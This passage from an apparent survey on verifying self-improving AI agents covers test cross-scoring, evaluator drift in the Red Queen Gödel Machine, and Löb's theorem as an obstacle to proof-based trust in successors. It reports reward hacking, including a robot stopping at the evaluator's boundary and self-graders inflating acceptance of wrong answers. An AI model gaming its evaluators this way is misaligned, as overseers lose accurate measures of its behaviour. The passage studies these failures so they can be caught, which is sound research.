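The new agent is worse on both tests, and the apparent gain comes entirely from an easier test. The company can split the 8 points in two ways, depending on whether it changes the agent or the test first:

$$88 - 80 = \underbrace{(76 - 80)}_{\text{agent: } -4} + \underbrace{(88 - 76)}_{\text{test: } +12}$$

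$$88 - 80 = \underbrace{(90 - 80)}_{\text{test: } +10} + \underbrace{(88 - 90)}_{\text{agent: } -2}$$

The splits differ because the agent's decline lowers its score more on one test than on the other. For example, half of the new test might consist of questions typical of the old one, and the other half of questions so easy that both agents always get them right. The old agent would then score 90 and the new one 88, a loss of 2 points instead of 4, because the easy questions can't show any decline. Failures would still rise by a fifth on both tests, from 20 to 24 on the old test and from 10 to 12 on the new one.

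The company should therefore report both differences rather than their average, −3, which is no more accurate than either. If it can report only one, it should report the difference on the old test, which is closer to the standard under which it approved the agent. Chance could also explain the 4-point difference, because its standard error is about 2.9 points with 400 questions per test and independent runs. To rule that out, the company would need more questions, or paired runs that vary less.

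Sometimes the two differences have opposite signs. If the old agent had scored 85 on the new test, the new agent would be 4 points worse on the old test and 3 points better on the new one. Averaging these differences would give −0.5, which would look like almost no change. If the differences are too large to be chance, someone has to read the cases on which the agents differ to find out why. The new agent may have gained a skill that only the new test covers and lost one that the old test covers. The old test may be parsing a new log format incorrectly. Or the new test may score the new agent too high, for instance because the same training changed both the agent and the model that grades it.

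If the agent has gained one skill and lost another, the company can decide whether the exchange is worth it. But new skills can't offset breaches of the no-data rule, so if the old test shows more breaches, the company should reject the update until someone shows that the old test is wrong about those cases.

### What the reference adds

Two tests can agree and both be wrong. The protected reference is there to catch this. Gong and colleagues define the change in risk from one version to the next as

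$$\Delta r = r(S_{t+1}; J^*, E^*) - r(S_t; J^*, E^*),$$

where $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are the old and new systems, $J^*$ is the reference evaluator and $E^*$ is a fixed test environment. A positive value means that the new system is riskier by this measure. They recommend a separate calculation for each kind of harm, and note that the difference alone doesn't prove that the update caused it.

The invoice company can also test the evaluators against a reference. Staff could label a few hundred past transfers as permitted or forbidden, and the company could count how often each evaluator agrees with the labels. Pu and colleagues similarly point out that rescoring earlier candidates under revised criteria makes the scores comparable, but that somebody still has to check that the new criteria are right.

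A reference can be out of the agent's reach and still repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator that selects updates has a bias that adds $b(S)$ points to the score of system $S$, and the reference shares a fraction $\lambda$ of that bias. If the reference's other errors average zero, it overstates the true gain by

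$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(S_{\text{initial}})\big].$$

For example, if the agent has learned to write longer reports and the evaluator's bias toward length adds 5 points to its scores, a reference with $\lambda = 0.6$ will show 3 points of improvement that didn't happen. A locked copy of the old evaluator will never change, but its $\lambda$ may be close to 1.

A judge from another developer may not be independent either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou in which a model's own judge went from accepting 72% of the model's answers to accepting 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

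### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators as part of the improvement loop. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Each archive entry is a workspace containing agents for the task, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta-agent that edits all of them, including itself. The software that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed.

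The system divides the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges the work of every task agent. Meanwhile, the meta-agents write new evaluators.
2. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers on an "anchor", a fixed set of cases with known answers. For paper reviewers, these are past decisions to accept or reject human-written papers, and for proof graders they are marks given by people.
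3. The best challenger takes over only if it beats the current evaluator. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a change, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps other results, such as whether a program passed its tests, and grades old work again only when the search returns to it.

The system compares cautious estimates of accuracy to avoid promoting an evaluator that was lucky. For an evaluator that got $s$ cases right and $f$ wrong, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution, which describes the accuracies consistent with those results. An evaluator that got 9 of 10 cases right has an estimate of about 0.64, so it ranks below one that got 80 of 100 right, whose estimate is about 0.73.

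Erasing the old scores prevents the search from comparing an agent graded by a lenient evaluator with one graded by a strict evaluator, but it doesn't measure how much stricter the new evaluator is. Chen and colleagues point out that the anchor makes successive evaluators comparable, but not the outputs they grade. To compare paper writers from different epochs, Iacob and colleagues had to score them all afterwards with a fixed panel of reviewers.

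The main comparison was with HGM-H, a similar search with fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best coder from the Red Queen search passed 23 of the 28 reserved tasks (82.1%) and the best from HGM-H passed 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the difference was three tasks out of 166.

The results for paper writing look stronger. At a similar search cost, the panel accepted 38.8% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the HGM-H writer's. The panel included the system's own reviewer, but the gap remains without it, at 42.0% and 25.7%. However, the writers and all four reviewers used the same language model, GPT-5.5, so the Red Queen writer may only have become better at producing papers that GPT-5.5 rates highly.

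In proof writing, including the system's own grader on the panel changed the ranking. With it, the best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also removed parts of the mechanism to see what each contributed. When the reviewer couldn't be replaced, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set, so its scores could no longer guide the search. Its accuracy on the anchor was 78.2%, compared with 91.2% for the reviewer found when replacement was allowed. When the system kept scores from displaced reviewers, the outdated evidence accumulated and replacements stopped.

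In proof grading, the full mechanism found a grader that agreed with human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a version without replacements. But a control that let the graders' code evolve while keeping the evaluator guiding the search fixed reached 65.7%. The margins of error are wide, so these experiments don't establish that replacing the search's evaluator produces better graders.

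The most useful check was on the code reviewers in the DeepSWE search, because the benchmark's tests showed which patches (proposed code changes) worked. The first three replacements raised the reviewer's anchor score from 0.03 to 0.22, but every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed their tests. The last reviewer had an anchor score of 0.48 and accepted only 21% of failing patches.

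That last comparison could be unfair, because the reviewers had seen different patches. On 337 patches that both the last reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, while its predecessors had accepted 85%. It also accepted fewer of the working patches, 47% compared with 89%. With working and failing patches weighted equally, accuracy rose from 52% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. So the last reviewer was better at telling working patches from failing ones, but much of the change was that it had become stricter.

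The system produced its best coder after only three replacements, while the reviewers were still accepting nearly everything, so their verdicts probably helped little in finding it. A company that watched only the anchor score would have thought its evaluator was improving well before the evaluator became useful.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Programming has tests, and people have graded many papers and proofs, but many alignment properties have no such record of correct answers. Examples include whether an agent would keep a rule in a situation nobody has imagined, and whether it behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching. The invoice company can label past breaches and use them as an anchor, but they cover only the kinds of breach it already knows about.

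Of the paper reviewers tested, the HGM-H reviewer was the most accurate on human-written papers, at 88%. It accepted 45% of those papers, but 64% of the HGM-H writer's and 86% of the best Red Queen writer's. Accuracy on the anchor therefore didn't ensure that it treated the system's own papers the same way. Similarly, an evaluator that recognises every breach in last year's logs could miss breaches by a new agent.

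Iacob and colleagues responded by giving new reviewers credit for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This credit made up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the rest still came from human-written papers. The search then found a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the same search.

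Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good, but no human reviewer read the AI-written ones. Giving the extra credit also meant assuming that papers the old reviewer accepted deserved rejection. An alignment evaluator trained this way would become stricter, and might be more accurate or might just reject harmless behaviour more often.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift across epochs if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased, and that a good anchor limits evaluators to the distinctions it already makes. Without an anchor, their rule has no independent evidence for choosing a new evaluator over the old one. The company can still score both agents with both evaluators, but people have to read the cases where the evaluators disagree and decide which one is right.

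### The evidence behind published claims

Researchers often leave out the comparisons that would settle these questions. Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted by 17 October 2026 and examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. They recorded which kinds of evidence each study reported, whatever the result.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
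|---|---|
| Some test beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 |
| A test on tasks never used to select anything | 54 of 90 |
| Scores from selection and from a separate test, for the same rounds | 10 of 90 |
| Separate tests of two or more complete runs of the loop | 20 of 90 |
| Old and new improvement procedures compared from the same start, with equal resources | 4 of the 26 claiming a better procedure |

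In 14 of the studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference governing the changes. The systems in these 8 may well have improved, but a rising score could be partly or entirely due to an easier evaluator.

Even with a fixed evaluator, a loop can accept changes that scored well only by chance, as the PACE experiment showed. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop that keeps every change with a new best score on a noisy test would accept, on average, about four of 99 proposals even if none were better than the original.

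Some studies did report enough to show how far selection scores can diverge from scores on separate tests. In ECG-RSI, the error rate on the cases used for feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. Wang's robot-learning system kept accepting changes that passed their tests, but it never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The robot had learned to stop exactly at the boundary where the evaluator counted it as having reached the object.

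Testing whether an improvement procedure has gotten better requires a comparison much like cross-scoring, because the procedure and the system it works on usually change together. A later procedure may produce larger gains only because the current system is easier to improve. MetaRSI, one of the four studies with a suitable test, ran the original and updated procedures on separate copies of the same system with equal budgets. The original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

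The counts are approximate. A language model did most of the initial coding, and in a random sample that people checked, its codes matched the final ones on 81% of items. In that sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems were tested on tasks never used for selection, compared with 60% in the full set, so the table probably makes the evidence look somewhat better than it is. Researchers may also have made some of the missing comparisons but left them out of their papers.

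Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers record every change to an evaluator, including what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores on a fixed reference before and after.

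## Approving a successor by proof, and why Löb's theorem stands in the way

A proof, unlike a test, can cover every case, including cases nobody has thought of. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that modifies itself only when it has a proof that justifies the change.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from a list of axioms. The axioms describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the machine's own initial code, and what its designers know about the environment. They also define utility, for instance as the expected total of future rewards. The axioms can include the machine's own code without circularity because a program can contain a full description of itself, as Thompson's self-printing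 program did.

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of a "target theorem" about it:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current code at time } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the result scores higher under the old one, so a rewrite that merely gave itself huge imaginary rewards would not qualify.

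Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, making the first rewrite the machine proves useful has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The target theorem compares making the rewrite now with keeping the current code. Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the comparison already includes everything the machine might find later. If a small speed-up today would prevent a much better rewrite tomorrow, the target theorem for the speed-up would be false.

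Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that it is better than waiting, given this utility function and this way of searching. The new program need not be the best possible, and the machine skips any improvement whose value it can't prove. If the environment or utility function is awkward enough, the machine may never find a target theorem and so never change. Moser and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for acceptance gates that require proof.

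The theorem also requires the target theorem to be true whenever the machine can prove it. Consistent axioms don't guarantee this, because they can still describe the hardware wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful without contradicting itself. The requirement is hard to meet for claims about the outside world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about goals in the environment depend on prior probabilities that somebody has to assume, and that even learning from experience assumes a reliable memory. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine would prove statements about probabilities.

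Even with true axioms, later rewrites pose a difficulty. Schmidhuber expects some target theorems to be easy to prove, such as one showing that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. But a faster search is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good. When asked what stops later rewrites from being destructive, Schmidhuber replies that the first proof must already take their effects into account. That is a strong guarantee if the machine can get it, but the machine must then prove something about how its successor will act on proofs that neither of them has found yet.

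### A successor that acts on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) studies this step in a simpler model. The world is deterministic and fully known, and an outcome either meets the agent's goal or doesn't. The agent reasons in a theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action meets the goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

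Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted this way of acting to "tile". A property tiles if an agent that has it has no incentive to build or become an agent without it. They also required the agent to approve the successor from general facts about how the successor reasons, without predicting what it will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

For example, let the goal be to set two registers (storage slots in a computer) to numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Suppose the agent, called the parent, leaves finding the numbers to a successor. The parent can see from the successor's code that the successor writes a pair only after proving in $T$ that the pair meets the goal. Let $W(x,y)$ mean that the successor writes $x$ and $y$, and let $G(x,y)$ mean that $x + y = 8$ and $xy = 12$. For any sentence $X$, let $\Box_T X$ mean that $X$ has a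 proof in $T$. The claim $\Box_T X$ is itself a statement of arithmetic, because one can number all proofs and check them by calculation.

The parent can prove that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$W(x,y) \to \Box_T\, G(x,y).$$

But what it has to establish before it may build the successor is

$$W(x,y) \to G(x,y).$$

To get from one to the other, it needs $\Box_T\, G(x,y) \to G(x,y)$: if $T$ proves that a pair meets the goal, then the pair does meet it. For a successor that might act on any kind of statement, the parent needs

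$$\Box_T X \to X$$

for every sentence $X$. This endless list of statements is the soundness schema for $T$.

If $T$ is consistent, the parent cannot prove the missing step even for the numbers 3 and 5. It can easily prove in $T$ that their product is not 12. But to show that the successor will never write 3 and 5 by mistake, it must also prove that $T$ contains no proof that $3 \times 5 = 12$. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including $3 \times 5 = 12$, so the parent would have to prove that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

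In this case, the successor could easily avoid the problem by adding and multiplying the numbers before writing them, because the parent can prove that a few lines of code add and multiply correctly. The same method works for any requirement that a simple calculation can settle before the agent acts. It doesn't work for a requirement such as "this new tool will never send an invoice outside the company", which concerns every future run of the tool. No finite set of trial runs can settle that, so the successor would have to rely on a proof, and the parent would have to trust that proof.

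### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that the difficulty extends far beyond consistency. Let $T$ be Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, or any stronger theory whose proofs a computer can check. Löb's theorem states that for any sentence $P$:

> If $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$, then $T$ proves $P$.

Here $\Box$ is short for $\Box_T$. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes, the consequence is that a proof system can't trust its own proofs of a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

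*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers. If $T$ could prove the seemingly modest statement "if $T$ proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture itself, without anyone having done any work on prime numbers. If the conjecture is false, $T$ would then have proved a falsehood.

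The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If $T$ proves $X$, then $T$ proves $\Box X$, because checking a given proof is just a calculation.
- (b) $T$ proves $\Box(X \to Y) \to (\Box X \to \Box Y)$, because one can join a proof of $X \to Y$ to a proof of $X$ and get a proof of $Y$.
- (c) $T$ proves $\Box X \to \Box\Box X$. This is fact (a) again, but now $T$ itself proves it.

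The proof also uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. Gödel's method of numbering sentences lets us write $L$ so that $T$ proves $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \to P$. In words, $L$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $P$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Then $T$ proves each of the following lines.

1. $L \to (\Box L \to P)$. This is half of the equivalence that defines $L$.
2. $\Box\big(L \to (\Box L \to P)\big)$. Line 1 has a proof, so by (a) $T$ proves that it has one.
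3. $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to P)$. By (b), a proof of $L$ would combine with the proof of line 1 to give a proof of $\Box L \to P$.
4. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box P)$. This applies (b) once more, to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$. This is (c).
6. $\Box L \to \Box P$. Lines 4 and 5 together show that if $L$ has a proof, so does $P$.
7. $\Box L \to P$. The assumption $\Box P \to P$ allows the step from "$P$ has a proof" to "$P$".
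8. $L$. Line 7 is what $L$ means, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
9. $\Box L$. Line 8 has a proof, so (a) applies.
10. $P$. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Everything up to line 6 holds in any such theory and for any $P$. The assumption is needed only at line 7, where the step from "provable" to "true" allows the theory to prove $P$ even when $P$ is absurd.

If a designer adds the missing axioms anyway, $T$ includes $\Box X \to X$ for every $X$, with $\Box$ referring to the enlarged theory. Löb's theorem then applies to every sentence. With $P$ as $3 \times 5 = 12$, the ten lines give a proof that 3 times 5 is 12. Since $T$ also proves that it isn't, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. The parent can then "prove" that any successor is safe, and the successor can "prove" that any pair of numbers meets the goal, so a proof in $T$ no longer distinguishes safe successors and actions from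 unsafe ones.

The Löbian obstacle is that the parent can't prove the soundness schema for its own theory, and becomes inconsistent if it assumes the schema. It therefore can't use the schema to approve a successor that acts on proofs in the same theory.

The obstacle doesn't show that the successor is faulty. If $T$ is consistent, the successor in the example can write only 2 and 6, in either order, because $T$ refutes every other pair. A person who believes that $T$ is consistent can easily conclude this, but the parent can't, because it may act only on what $T$ proves. If the parent reasoned in a stronger theory, it could approve the same successor.

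### Checking a proof instead of trusting a verdict

The parent can also check a particular proof despite the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports a proof of the statement the machine needs, the machine can't act on the report, which establishes only that the statement is provable. But it can fetch the proof and check it line by line. It has then proved the statement for itself and may act. Oddly, as Weaver observes, the machine has to carry out the check in full even though it knows how the check will turn out.

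This is a good reason for a company to require the proof along with the verdict. A proof checker can be a small program that people have examined carefully, and it doesn't matter how clever or untrustworthy the proof's author was, provided the statement proved is the one the company cares about. But checking each proof is a poor substitute for general trust. A proof may be far too long to write down even when there is a short argument that it exists, which is another of Weaver's cases. And after a self-modification, the old agent can't check proofs unless somebody has kept it, or at least its proof checker, running separately.

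An obvious objection is that people manage well without proving that human reasoning is sound. A mathematician who hears that a respected colleague has proved a theorem will usually believe it and use it without reading the proof. People also expect to trust their own conclusions tomorrow. If this is reasonable for them, it may be a mistake to demand a proof of soundness.

People do seem to have a workable way of trusting one another, so such a way presumably exists. But they trust with less than complete confidence, they are sometimes wrong, and nobody can state exactly what rule they follow. A designer who wants an agent to trust in the same way has to write down a rule, and the most natural one, "whatever my theory proves is true", is inconsistent when the agent applies it to its own theory. The human record is also weak evidence about long series of rewrites, because a small risk of misplaced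 trust that is tolerable between colleagues adds up over many updates.

Schmidhuber argues that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, people can't do much better than the machine, but Löb's theorem suggests an exception. Someone who is convinced, for whatever reason, that $T$ is sound can add that belief to $T$ as new axioms, which gives a stronger theory. Adding such axioms is also the simplest way to let an agent approve a successor.

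### Successors with weaker theories

Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with the soundness schema for $T_0$ added, $T_2$ be $T_1$ with the schema for $T_1$ added, and so on. None of these theories proves its own soundness, but each one after $T_0$ proves the soundness of the one before it. So an agent that reasons in $T_1$ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in $T_0$. In the register example, the missing step from $\Box_{T_0}\, G(x,y)$ to $G(x,y)$ is now one of the parent's axioms. This creates no contradiction because the parent assumes the soundness of a weaker theory than its own.

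The successor, however, reasons in $T_0$ and can't approve another agent that reasons in $T_0$. An agent that starts with $T_30$ and updates itself every night can approve 30 successors. After that it has to stop or switch to a still weaker theory, even though nothing has gone wrong. It also can't return to a stronger theory. A proof in $T_2$ that $T_3$ is sound would also prove $T_2$ sound, because $T_3$ contains all of $T_2$.

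The designer could start much higher, at $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, which would allow nightly updates for more than 2,700 years, and even larger numbers are easy to write down. The designer could also start with $T_\omega$, a theory that combines all the finitely numbered ones and proves each of them sound. But an agent using $T_\omega$ must give its successor some particular theory $T_n$, after which only finitely many updates remain. Mathematicians can continue the labels far beyond $\omega$, using the infinite numbers called ordinals, but every descending series of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

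A limited supply of theories may be enough for an agent that will only ever make a limited number of updates. The main drawback for such an agent is that every successor is weaker at mathematics than the agent that built it, when self-improvement is supposed to make successors more capable.

Goodstein sequences show what the agent loses. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. To get the next term, you replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. You then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't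 prove this, although it can prove it for each starting number separately.

An agent using $T_1$ can prove the general statement, provided the soundness schema also covers statements with a variable that stands for a number, as it does in Weaver's version. $T_0$ proves that for every $n$ there is a proof in $T_0$ that the sequence starting from $n$ reaches 0. $T_1$ contains $T_0$, so it proves this too, and its extra axioms then allow it to conclude that every sequence reaches 0, which $T_0$ cannot prove.

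Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can always take that step for itself. A theory $S$ can prove that, for every $g$, it has a proof of the statement "$g$ is not the number of a proof of $0 = 1$". If $g$ is not the number of such a proof, a mechanical check confirms it. If $g$ is the number of such a proof, $S$ is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement. If $S$ could go from there to "no $g$ is the number of a proof of $0 = 1$", it would prove its own consistency.

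Now suppose that an agent using $T_1$ may install only programs that always finish, and must decide whether to install one that computes Goodstein sequences for any number a user enters. It can approve the program. Its successor, using $T_0$, can prove that the program finishes for 4 or for 1,000, but not for every input, so it can never approve it. Few practical programs depend on facts like this, and the loss would probably never affect the invoice agent. It would matter more for an agent whose job is to verify other complicated systems, and each later step down the chain brings a further loss.

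### Agents with limited time for proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real computer can search only for proofs up to some length. One might therefore hope that an agent could trust a successor's proofs up to, say, a million characters, without ever needing the full soundness schema.

Critch's theorem closes off the most convenient version of this idea. Let $\Box_k X$ mean that $X$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. Consider a system with an adjustable setting $k$, such as the amount of memory, and let $p(k)$ be some statement about the system at that setting. At setting $k$, the system accepts proofs of up to $f(k)$ characters. Critch proves that if

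$$T \text{ proves that for all } k,\ \ \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k),$$

then there is some number $\hat{k}$ such that

$$T \text{ proves that for all } k > \hat{k},\ \ p(k).$$

So if the parent could show in one general argument that the successor's proofs of $p(k)$ are trustworthy at every setting, it could already prove $p(k)$ itself for all large settings.

For this to hold, the limit $f(k)$ has to grow fast enough. Let $\mathcal{E}(n)$ be the length of proof that $T$ needs to confirm that a proof of $n$ characters exists. Then $f(k)$ must eventually exceed every constant multiple of $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$, for every constant $c$. The logarithm appears because writing the number $k$ takes about $\log k$ characters. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in practical proof software, so a limit that grows faster than $\log k$, which grows very slowly, would be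 enough. The proof follows the same ten lines as before, with a self-referring sentence about short proofs and with the length tracked at every step.

The bounded theorem also has consequences for programs that people can run. Critch considers two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within $k$ characters, that the other will cooperate. For large enough $k$, both find the proof and cooperate, although it seems that each should wait for the other until both give up. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked to predict this all either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument. Intuitions about what self-referring programs can prove are evidently unreliable, even when the programs have limited resources, which is a good reason to let software check such results. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency,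 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, built a framework for studying such programs and checked it in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Some of their results still depend on an open question about proof length.

A parent can still establish trust for one fixed limit. For example, it could go through every text of 1,000 characters and confirm that none is a proof of a false statement about the registers. With 50 different symbols, there are about $10^{1699}$ such texts. Arguments much shorter than this search may exist, but Critch's method suggests that none can be much shorter than the limit, because a sufficiently short one would again let $T$ prove the statement outright. The parent would then need a proof roughly as long as the longest proof it wanted to trust. This might be acceptable for a successor with the same resources, but it is discouraging for one meant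 to find much longer proofs than its parent can.

### Agents that do not reason by proof

The most serious objection is that no AI system in use decides what to do by proving theorems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present their agents as a simplified model, not a design for a real system, which would have to deal with uncertainty. The case for studying the model is that it makes the difficulty exact. If an agent can't justify trusting an identical successor even in a fully known world with perfect logic, it would be rash to assume that the justification comes automatically in a messier one.

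That argument justifies caution, but it doesn't show that the same obstacle exists in real systems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) partly fills that gap. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only facts (a) to (c) and a self-referring sentence, so it works equally well if $\Box X$ means "the agent knows $X$" or "the agent believes $X$", as long as the same facts hold. They do hold in standard logics of knowledge and belief. Logics of knowledge usually add that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema. Logics of belief usually add only that an agent doesn't believe a contradiction. This is the single instance $\Box(0 = 1) \to 0 = 1$, from which Löb's theorem yields $0 = 1$.

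*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and it proposes two replacements. This result is stronger than one about theorem provers alone, but it is still about idealised models. Fact (b) would require a language model to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and it doesn't. The experiments on self-reports also showed that it doesn't reliably know what it believes. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but these failings give us little reason to trust its judgement of a successor.

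Weaker kinds of trust may also avoid the theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that use arguments that fall short of proof to estimate whether a statement is true, and revise the estimate when new arguments come in. According to the paper, Löb's theorem and similar results don't seem to apply to these programs, so such a program might be able to trust itself, but the paper doesn't prove this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It treats the Löbian obstacle as limiting recursive self-improvement but not ruling it out.

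Companies now approve updates by testing, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't block those updates. It affects a company that wants its agent to replace the tests with a guarantee covering all later versions, because the agent can't prove that guarantee directly in its own theory. The company could change the logic, let the agent weigh probabilities instead of demanding proof, or keep a proof checker outside the agent's control.

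## Ways around the obstacle within logic, and what each costs

An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can approve a chain of only seven successors, each weaker than the last. Several repairs allow a chain of any length, and they differ mainly in what the agent has to believe or give up.

### An endless series of theories

The obvious way to avoid running out of theories is to number them in the other direction. The first agent reasons in $U_0$, its successor in $U_1$, and so on without end, and each theory contains ordinary arithmetic plus the axioms

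$$\Box_{U_{n+1}} X \to X$$

for every sentence $X$. No theory assumes its own soundness, so Löb's theorem seems not to apply. But all the theories follow one pattern, and $U_0$ can see this. Anyone who takes a proof in $U_0$ and raises every index by 1 has a proof in $U_1$. So $U_0$ can prove that $U_1$ proves everything $U_0$ does, at least for sentences that don't mention the numbering. Since it already trusts $U_1$, it ends up trusting itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent.

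Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper repairs this with a construction known as Marcello's waterfall, after Marcello Herreshoff. It puts a condition in front of each axiom. Let $Z$ be a much stronger theory, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics. Let $\psi(n)$ mean "$n$ is not the number of a proof of $0 = 1$ in $Z$". The axioms of $U_n$ become

$$\psi(n) \to (\Box_{U_{n+1}} X \to X).$$

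For any particular $n$, a calculation confirms $\psi(n)$, so each agent can remove the condition and trust its successor. Raising the indices works only if the condition holds at every later level. To prove that, $U_0$ would have to prove that $Z$ is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

To show that $U_0$ is consistent, suppose it proves $0 = 1$. Ordinary arithmetic is true, so the first false line of the proof must be one of the new axioms. For that axiom to be false, $\psi(0)$ must hold and $U_1$ must prove something false. The proof in $U_1$ then has its own first false line, which requires $\psi(1)$ and a false theorem of $U_2$, and so on forever. Every $\psi(n)$ would then hold, so $Z$ would be consistent. A theory only slightly stronger than arithmetic can formalize this reasoning. If $U_0$ proved $0 = 1$, that theory could verify the proof and so prove that $Z$ is consistent. It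 is too weak to prove that, so $U_0$ is consistent.

The drawback is that $U_0$ proves that ZF contains a contradiction. $U_0$ proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held at every level, and therefore that the condition fails at some level, which means that ZF is contradictory. An agent using $U_0$ that may install only programs that eventually finish would therefore approve one that searches for a contradiction in ZF and stops when it finds one, even though, as far as anyone knows, that program runs forever.

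A cleverer condition would not remove the problem. In his write-up of a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about every infinite series of theories in which each theory extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound. The axioms of such theories can hold only in number systems with extra, infinitely large "numbers" (nonstandard models), so each theory proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

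An endless series of agents can avoid false beliefs if each trusts its successor about fewer kinds of statements. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a series in which every theory proves only true statements and each trusts the next about statements of the form "for all $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a calculation can settle $\psi(\ell)$ for each $\ell$. "No invoice leaves the company without permission on day $\ell$" fits this form if a program can simulate the agent's surroundings. "Every supplier eventually gets an answer" doesn't fit unless it is given a deadline, such as "within ten days". The invoice company could probably accept this restriction, since it mostly wants rules that hold every day and tasks with deadlines.

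### Trust that falls by one at each step

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, also in the 2013 paper, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ to arithmetic, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. The enlarged theory, $T_\kappa$, has the axioms

$$\kappa > 0 \to \big(\Box_{T_\kappa} X \to X[\kappa - 1]\big)$$

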